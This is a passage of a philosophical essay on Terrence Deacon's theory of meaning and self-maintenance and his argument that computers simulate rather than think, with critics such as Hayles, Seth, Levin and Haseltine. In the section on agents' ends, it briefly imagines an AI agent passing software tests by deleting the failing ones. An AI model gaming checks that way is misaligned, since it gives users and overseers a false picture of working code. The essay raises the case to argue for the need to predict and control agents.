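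Deacon's objection to the idea of a genetic program is more general than Griffiths's. He uses the phrase "misplaced aboutness" for the mistake of locating the content of information in one part of a process, such as a DNA molecule or an algorithm. Griffiths's argument is more secure because it rests on how cells work and would hold even if Deacon were wrong about absence. Griffiths is also willing to use information theory to analyse causes in a cell, which requires statistics but no appeal to purpose.

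Alan Love's view is the closest to Deacon's. He distinguishes covariation, in which one thing varies reliably enough with another to predict it, from "aboutness", and warns that biologists slide from one to the other. The antenna's output covaried with the radiation from the sky long before anyone took it to be about the early universe. (In his closing narration, Kuhn somewhat confusingly calls covariation "algorithmic information", which in mathematics means the length of the shortest program that can produce a given string.) Love advises keeping the two apart, while Deacon also wants to explain how aboutness could develop from covariation.

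### Does self-preservation explain aboutness?

Love's example of a rodent's alarm call is a good test of Deacon's theory. When one animal sees a bird of prey and calls, the others take cover. Love wonders whether the call has to communicate danger from the air or only danger. On Deacon's account, the call matters because it helps the listeners survive. But they survive equally well whether it means "hawk", "danger above" or "hide", so we can't tell from its usefulness which of these it means.

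Deacon noticed a similar puzzle outside an office where he once worked. A few trees near an automatic streetlamp and a ventilation exhaust always shed their leaves later than the others. One could say they misread the lamp and the warm air as signs that winter was far off. But if the lamp and exhaust were reliable signs of conditions in that spot, the trees may have read them correctly. Deacon prefers to judge by whether the response helps the tree now, rather than only by what the mechanism evolved to do.

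This account has an advantage over theories that define function entirely by past selection, because organisms can put old traits to new uses. Feathers, for instance, probably began as insulation. But the account makes lucky mistakes hard to describe. If a rodent mistakes a toy kite for a hawk, runs away and so happens to escape a snake, its response has helped it survive even though there was no hawk.

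Deacon welcomes some of this looseness. Selection removes only responses that fail, and he thinks this is why people can stretch a word like "shadow" to cover a shadow of doubt or a rain shadow. That is a plausible account of how meanings change, but the theory still has to explain the fairly definite meaning of "shadow" that lets people understand "a shadow of doubt" the first time they hear it.

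For a tree, Deacon starts from self-maintenance, which involves no representation, so he doesn't presuppose aboutness. From there he arrives at a sense in which a response can go well or badly. This is a reasonable explanation of why a signal matters to an organism, but it only loosely settles what the signal is about.

The Bell Labs hiss is a harder case because Penzias and Wilson's survival presumably didn't depend on whether they traced it to the early universe or kept blaming pigeons. The hiss became evidence of the early universe because people who could already think about the early universe made the connection, and the theory has not yet explained that ability. Deacon suggests that brains must repeat the logic of selection at a higher level, with interpretations competing as organisms do. But he calls the essay "only the barest outline" of a theory, and says it needs more precise mathematics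 and that many levels of organisation separate simple biological functions from human thought.

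## Why Deacon says computing is not thinking

A laptop handles billions of signals a second, but on Deacon's theory none of them matters to the laptop, because it does nothing to keep itself existing. He thinks the same is true of the most capable AI systems, and that this is why they don't think.

Kuhn has interviewed Deacon about AI. Closer To Truth lists his fellow guests in *What Does Transhumanism Foreshadow?* as Paul Griffiths, Nathan Lents, Carol Cleland, Quayshawn Spencer, Rachell Powell, S. Joshua Swamidass and Massimo Pigliucci. The programme publishes transcripts of some episodes, but none is known for this one, so it is unclear what Deacon said or where the others disagreed with him. Griffiths is suspicious of comparing organisms to computers, so he probably shares some of Deacon's doubts. The best sources for Deacon's argument are a university talk, a co-written paper and four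 podcast interviews, none made for Kuhn.

### No gravity in the simulation

In a 2025 interview with the theologian Ilia Delio on the podcast Hunger for Wholeness, *How Abstractions Impact Ecological Crisis with Terrence Deacon (Part 1)*, Deacon calls "artificial intelligence" a terrible name and prefers "simulation of intelligence". Astronomers can simulate the orbits of the planets, he says, but the simulation has no gravity, mass or velocity. In the same way, he says, AI has no mind, value, truth or falsity, except "that which we impose on it".

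Together with what he told Jim Rutt, this gives roughly the following argument, though Deacon doesn't number the steps himself:

1. People assign the meaning of a computer's operations.
2. The machine's physical workings do not depend on that meaning.
3. Nothing is good or bad for the machine, because it does not maintain itself.
4. So the machine has no ends, and nothing it processes has any significance for it.

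The same pattern of voltages in a memory chip can stand for the number 65 or the letter A, depending on the program. The circuits respond only to the voltages, so a payroll program would run just as well if the employees on its list had never existed.

But neurons don't respond to meaning either. A neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, whatever the thought it contributes to is about. Deacon therefore needs another way for meaning to make a difference to a brain, and self-maintenance provides one. An animal that misjudges a cliff edge may die, and its neurons die with it. If the payroll computer pays the wrong people, the mistake itself does nothing to the computer. Its owner may scrap it, but only because the mistake matters to the owner. Deacon's argument therefore depends mostly on his claim about self-maintenance.

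Deacon also said on The Jim Rutt Show that something as simple as an autogen could respond to its surroundings in ways that are good or bad for it, but only a system with a model of the world, such as an animal with a brain, can be right or wrong about the world. A language model seems to have something like a model of the world, since it can answer questions about places and events. But Deacon would say its errors are errors only for the people who read them, just as a broken thermometer is wrong only for someone who wants to know the temperature.

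He also objects to treating a thought as a state of the brain, the way a stored number is a state of a chip. He told Rutt that a mental representation is an activity, like a flame, rather than a set of switch settings. In the abstract for the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh Psychology Keynote Talk*, he contrasts the step-by-step states of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with self-organising dynamics. He also compares how perceptions take shape from second to second with how an embryo's cells become different from one another.

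This contrast doesn't clearly exclude computers. The stored numbers in a language model do nothing until someone runs it, but a running model is a process too. A better contrast is in how the two processes get their form. Engineers design chips so that heat and leaking charge don't affect the result, whereas Deacon thinks that a brain's patterns arise from its physical tendencies, as hexagonal cells do in a heated liquid. If he is right, brains and computers work very differently, but it would take a further argument to show that only the brain's way counts as thinking.

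### Why symbols need icons and indices

Deacon's other argument is about symbols and goes back to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deacon told Delio that he wrote his undergraduate thesis on Peirce in the 1970s and went to Harvard hoping to study Peirce's unpublished papers. He never got to see them, and moved to neuroscience.

Peirce distinguished three ways for one thing to stand for another, and a harbour sign might use all three. A drawing of a boat is an *icon*, which works by likeness. An arrow towards the quay is an *index*, which works by a physical connection to what it indicates, so it misleads people if someone turns the post. Deacon's own example of an index is a fever, which is physically connected to the state of the body. The word "ferry" is a *symbol*, which works by convention and needn't look like a ferry or be near one.

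In the abstract of his 2023 talk at New York University, Deacon argues that symbols can refer to absent things only because that ability grows out of the use of icons and indices. People who compare minds to computers often treat a symbol as any token that a rule links to something else, which he calls "a caricature of linguistic reference".

Suppose a traveller who knows no Hungarian has only a Hungarian dictionary without pictures. Each definition leads her only to more Hungarian words. She could learn which words tend to go together without finding out that any of them refers to bread. Then a baker holds up a loaf and says the word. After enough of these lessons, she can use the dictionary to learn words for things that nobody can hold up, such as debt.

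A language model that has learned only from text seems to be in the traveller's position before she meets the baker. Deacon told Delio that human words are "ungrounded", because they neither resemble things nor correlate directly with them. He thinks this lets people represent what is abstract or absent, and also leads them into "weird disconnected behaviors". The lack of grounding may also help explain why language models work so well, since a machine could learn much less from text alone if words resembled their objects or depended on being near them.

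The argument from symbols is weaker against a system with a camera. A photograph of a loaf is an icon because it resembles the loaf, and an index because light from the loaf produced it. A system that has learned from captioned photographs has had something like the baker's lesson. Deacon could answer that the camera adds only likeness and physical connection, which are everywhere in nature and become signs only when something uses them as signs. In his theory, only a self-maintaining system can do that, so this argument also depends on his claim about self-maintenance.

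### From simulation to "deep fake"

Deacon gave the New York talk on 30 March 2023, four months after the release of ChatGPT. His abstract ends by replacing Descartes's "cogito ergo sum" with "I feel therefore I'm real". The next day he debated the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles. In Antikythera's *Cognitive Modes and Their Relation to Large Language Models (LLMs)*, she argues that language models have cognitive capabilities and that ChatGPT's texts are "more than probabilistic projections". But she largely agrees with Deacon that only humans, as far as anyone knows, can sustain abstract symbolic thought. In *Can Computers Create Meanings?* (2021), Hayles described meanings as circulating through groups of people and computers working together. On that view, a computer can help make meaning without having a self.

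Deacon came fairly close to this picture two years later. In *Large Language Models as symbolic DNA of cultural dynamics* (2025), Pourdavood, Jacob and Deacon compare language models to DNA, which preserves patterns that have been useful to cells. They argue that the models preserve compressed patterns of human expression, like "fossils" of the living exchanges that produced them. These patterns become meaningful only when people reinterpret them, and the results can then feed back into human creativity. On this view, language models are neither autonomous intelligences nor "mere programmed mimicry".

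The comparison with DNA fixes a weakness in the first premise of the argument against computers. No programmer chose what each of the billions of numbers in a language model stands for, so it is misleading to say that people assigned their meanings. Pourdavood and colleagues can say instead that the patterns came from people, much as a gene comes from ancestors that survived. The comparison works less well for whatever reads the patterns, because DNA helps to build the cellular machinery that reads it, but a language model doesn't build its readers, some of which are now other programs.

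Deacon still sees benefits in the technology. In the second interview with Delio, Hunger for Wholeness' *How to "Fall Up" into a Collective Future with Terrence Deacon*, he recalls Socrates' worry that writing would weaken people's memories. Deacon thinks it did, but adds that he knows what Socrates was thinking because someone wrote it down. He says that language models now hold nearly everything written in English, and that people will gain from them while becoming more dependent on them and on one another.

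Deacon compares the danger to that of Narcissus, who died gazing at his reflection because he took it for another person. He points out that mirrors are useful to people who know what they are looking at. He plans a later book, possibly subtitled "Why Computers Don't Think and Brains Don't Compute". One reason he insists on the difference is that people who think computers and brains do the same thing won't work out how to combine them well.

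Deacon's most recent phrase, "deep fake", is harsher. It appears in The Trajectory's *AI Is a "Deep Fake of Intelligence"* (2026), an interview of nearly two hours with Daniel Faggella, released on 8 May. According to the programme's summary, Deacon applies the phrase to language models because they imitate language convincingly but have no desires, knowledge or concern for the truth. This adds a risk of deception that is absent from a simulation of the planets but was already present in the story of Narcissus. The phrase also sounds closer to the "mimicry" that he and his co-authors had rejected a year earlier. The underlying argument seems unchanged, though, since a system with no stake in anything has no reason to care about truth.

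### Meaning and ability

The comparison with planets favors Deacon's argument because a simulated planet obviously has no gravitational pull. But some simulations do what they simulate. A phone's calculator app imitates a pocket calculator, and its sums are real sums. If intelligence means the ability to solve problems, it is like addition, and a good enough simulation of it is real intelligence. It may be more like gravity if it means having a mind to which things matter.

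Deacon's argument is mostly about minds and meaning, and he readily grants that tools can do things people do badly. The closest he comes to saying that computers can't do something is in the paper on DNA, where he and his co-authors write that the significance of language models "lies not in rivaling human intelligence". They see the models as a tool for self-reflection and for playing with hypotheses in a "low-stakes, simulated environment".

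That is out of date as an account of what AI can do. In 2026 AI systems proved mathematical results that people had tried and failed to prove. A simple program can check a formally written proof step by step, so nobody has to reinterpret it to make it valid. Systems that find such proofs rival human intelligence in the ordinary sense. But the proofs don't show that anything in the machine understood the mathematics or cared whether the result was true, because a proof is equally valid no matter what produced it.

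Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, separates intelligence from consciousness more clearly than Deacon does. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation, which is close to Deacon's view. Yet he accepts that today's systems are "arguably already intelligent, at least in some ways" and expects them to get smarter. Both men could therefore accept the new proofs without changing their minds about consciousness, although Deacon's slogan about simulated intelligence makes it sound as though he couldn't.

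Seth also worries about machines that only seem conscious. He writes that people who believe their AI companions have feelings are open to exploitation, and that people who get used to ignoring such apparent feelings may become more brutal. Deacon's Narcissus example illustrates only the first danger.

### Whose ends does an agent pursue?

An AI agent can take actions as well as answer questions. If someone tells it to make a piece of software pass its tests, it might try a repair, read the error message and try another. It is working towards something that doesn't exist yet, which sounds like Deacon's description of purpose. He would presumably treat the agent as he treats the thermostat, and say that the purpose belongs to the people who made it and use it.

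This is harder to accept if the agent passes the tests by deleting the ones that fail, which neither the user nor the developer intended. The agent tries another route when someone blocks the first, so it isn't malfunctioning in the way a stuck thermostat is. It has ends in the sense that it adjusts its behaviour to bring about a result, though not in Deacon's sense, since it is no better or worse off if the tests fail. Anyone who wants to predict or control the agent has to take those ends into account, so Deacon's theory is no reassurance about what it might do.

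Johannes Jaeger, a researcher at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna, instead points to the ability to judge which problems are relevant. In Brain Inspired's *Agency and the Cyborg Myth*, he discusses this ability, which he thinks living things have and AI lacks. An AI agent can decide which error to repair first, but a person decided that the software was worth repairing. People didn't decide to care about food either, but Deacon can explain that food matters to them because they would die without it. He can say that nothing matters to the agent in that way.

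### Could a machine have ends?

William Haseltine, a former Harvard Medical School professor, thinks AI is already alive. *A New Form Of Life* (Haseltine, 2026) defines life by reproduction, variation, selection and the use of energy, and finds all four in AI. Haseltine answers the objection that AI depends on people for hardware and electricity by arguing that everything alive depends on its surroundings. A virus can't reproduce without a cell, and people can't survive without air and food.

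Self-maintenance is missing from his list. A mule is alive although it is normally sterile, and it heals when it is hurt. A chain letter meets the criteria of reproduction, variation and selection better than a mule does, since people copy it, alter it and pass on the more persuasive versions. It also uses energy, if it can rely on people for that as a virus relies on cells. In his reply about surroundings, Haseltine also overlooks the difference between supplying something and repairing it. A person with a cut finger needs food, but the body does the healing, whereas technicians replace a failed chip in a data centre.

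Viruses are awkward for Deacon too. He spoke to Rutt of the "sentience" of a virus, using the word very broadly, but a host cell builds the virus's parts. If a virus can still count as sentient, Haseltine could fairly ask why a program that people copy and run cannot. Deacon would do better to reserve the word for things that make some of their own parts, as the autogen would.

The biologist Michael Levin agrees with Deacon that computation doesn't fully explain living or thinking systems, but he draws the opposite conclusion about machines. In *Ingressing Minds*, Levin (2026) asks where newly engineered life forms get their properties, since they have no history of selection. He proposes that patterns from a non-physical space, some of which are kinds of minds, shape physical things to varying degrees. In his view, these patterns aren't limited to living beings, so the distinction between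 organisms and machines is artificial.

Deacon also wants to explain purpose without relying on a history of selection, but he can't accept Levin's explanation, which appeals to non-physical patterns. He told Delio that every constraint is embodied in something, and he traces the idea of a separable mind back through Descartes to Plato. If Levin is right, much of *Incomplete Nature* is unnecessary.

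Deacon's theory seems to commit him to the view that a machine could have ends, even without Levin's patterns. He doesn't appear to have said outright whether this is possible, and the summary on The Trajectory refers only to "current" models and "today's AI systems". But in the New York abstract, he says that coupled self-organising processes can preserve their organisation "despite radical substrate change", so the material shouldn't matter. By his definition, a chemist who built an autogen would have made an artificial thing with ends.

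Existing machines are a long way from that. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its dock when its battery is low, but it can't make a battery. A robot that replaced its worn parts with spares would come closer, though it would still depend on whoever made the spares. To match the autogen, a group of robots would have to turn raw materials into new parts, including parts for the equipment that makes them. They could still need ore and sunlight, since the autogen needs raw materials too.

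Such robots could be quite stupid, since even an autogen would have ends in Deacon's sense, and it could do almost nothing except close its shell. An AI can prove theorems without having any such ends. If the robots could talk, their concern for their own survival might explain why the word "battery" mattered to them, but not how they could talk about a distant galaxy. Deacon's theory has the same difficulty explaining how people can do so.
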